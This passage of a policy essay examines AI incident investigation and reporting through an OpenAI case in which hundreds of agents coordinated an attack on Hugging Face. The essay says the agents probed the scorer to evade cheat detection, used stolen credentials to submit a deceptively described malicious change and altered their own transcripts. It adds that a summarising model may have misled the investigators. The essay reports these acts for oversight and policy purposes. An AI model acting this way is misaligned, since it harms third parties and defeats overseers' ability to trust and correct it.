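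A wider trigger would bring in many more reports, and a state agency without enough qualified staff would end up like the reviewers who have 19 seconds per case. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That concern is fair, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. But an agency can still sort through reports it doesn't need, so they are a smaller problem than reports it never receives.

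California may widen the duty to report incidents. In November, state officials recommended more incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals are not law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

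### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The fullest outside account of the attack came from an inquiry that no law required. OpenAI let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. They spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

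OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them not intended for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

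The inquiry answered these questions in detail. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents to sacrifice their own tasks for experiments that might help the group. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked because they believed it would check whether they had cheated, although OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

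METR has described the access that a full investigation needs, and The Decoder summarises the list. At OpenAI, the investigators had only some of it:

| Access METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5% of the agents), but not the research prototype (about 95%) |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with some activity missing from most |
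| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data, for example to count earlier incidents | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| For deeper inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, so even its own researchers couldn't run it. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also made the main evidence inaccessible.

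For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the gaps in this set, and OpenAI supplied a much larger one for the third visit. A company with something to hide would probably not have supplied it. But the investigators could ask for more data only because OpenAI kept inviting them back.

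The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

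### Who examines the managers?

The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The first warning in late May and the slow response on 19 July were outside the period it examined. The restart on 7 July was within that period, but none of the seven questions was about who had approved it or why.

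Nguyen and colleagues object to this focus. They argue that calling agents "rogue" or "misaligned" hides the decisions of the people who set the agents' goals and limits, and that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. Nathan Calvin, of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report was good but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

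Nguyen and colleagues are right about the gap. The worst failures of the summer were decisions to continue, and studying the agents' reasoning can't explain those decisions. But they go too far in treating the agents' behaviour as simply the result of human decisions. Managers need to know how agents behave in order to decide well. For instance, the finding about impossible tasks gives them something specific to check before the next test, and a reason to ask why nobody had checked it before.

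Investigators also have good reason to start with a quick, limited inquiry. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, while a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues published 28 days after agreeing terms with OpenAI, when other developers were running similar tests and could use the findings. The NTSB works similarly. After the Uber crash in Tempe, it published preliminary facts in about two months and its full findings in 20 months.

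The NTSB was always going to finish its work, but nobody has a clear duty to complete METR's. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, and Toh (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should examine systemic failures. But the subcommittee's chairman said Altman had declined an invitation to testify at a Senate hearing in September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Prosecutors can compel answers, but they look for broken laws, and employees who fear prosecution will say as little as possible.

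Other critics question the investigators' independence. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile blog post, points out that the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, with data OpenAI had assembled and a model it had supplied, and that OpenAI could redact their report. OpenAI did redact some information about how the prototype was trained and used. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it.

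They also admit that, while writing, they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this. Their admission is also the best argument for giving investigators a legal right of entry, because someone who needs another invitation can't be fully independent.

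The terms of external review vary considerably. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication when METR reviewed part of its August Risk Report, although it redacted nothing. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report. In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its systems, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. This should improve the evidence, but Anthropic can presumably still withdraw the access.

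### What makes aviation inquiries work

The NTSB is independent of both the airlines and the aviation regulator. It can demand documents and testimony, and it takes custody of the flight recorders. Its job is to find causes and recommend changes, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It can't order anyone to adopt a recommendation, but the Department of Transportation has to reply within 90 days.

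The NTSB also relies on the companies it investigates. Boeing's engineers help investigate crashes of Boeing aircraft because few other people understand the planes as well. METR's reliance on OpenAI's staff is therefore not a fault in itself, but it matters who controls the inquiry. In 2024, after a Boeing employee gave reporters unreleased details about a panel that had blown off a 737 MAX, the NTSB cut off the company's access to its investigative information. In the OpenAI investigation, the company decided what the investigators could publish.

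Aviation also has a confidential system for near misses, which began after a preventable crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after making the same mistake. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

The regulator set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

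For AI incidents, legislators could create an investigator with the power to demand evidence and a neutral body to receive confidential reports. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public through its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but a developer's employee gets no waiver of discipline from her employer in return for reporting.

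Other conditions would be harder to reproduce. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and anyone in the field would recognise an anonymous account of the Hugging Face attack. Lessons about one type of aircraft also stay useful for decades, whereas developers replace their models within months. Unlike aircraft, AI systems may also try to alter their own records, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts.

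### Have incident databases changed anything?

Several public databases collect records of AI failures. The best known, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and draws mainly on news reports. Its founders modelled it on aviation's incident records, hoping that developers would stop repeating each other's mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that incident records change how people think. Wang and colleagues (2024) built Farsight, a tool that shows developers news of relevant AI incidents while they write instructions for a model. In a study of 42 people who were building AI prototypes, those who had used Farsight became better at spotting possible harms on their own. But the tool also suggested harms directly, so the incident reports may not account for all of the improvement. The study also didn't follow the prototypes to see whether they harmed fewer people.

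There is much less evidence that companies have changed their practices. News stories seldom explain the technical cause of a failure, and no developer has to respond to an entry in a database. Carl Macrae described a similar problem in health care in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016), arguing that hospitals had copied aviation's habit of collecting reports without putting the same effort into investigating them.

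Detailed disclosure by one developer may prompt others to check their own records. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement in July, according to The Next Web. The timing suggests that the announcement prompted them to look, though they might have found the breakouts anyway. Improvised message boards have also been found among other companies' agents, so OpenAI could have helped its competitors know what to look for by warning them in May.

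California will publish its first annual summary of critical safety incidents, in anonymized form, in 2027. As officials currently read the law, the summary would leave out the Hugging Face attack.
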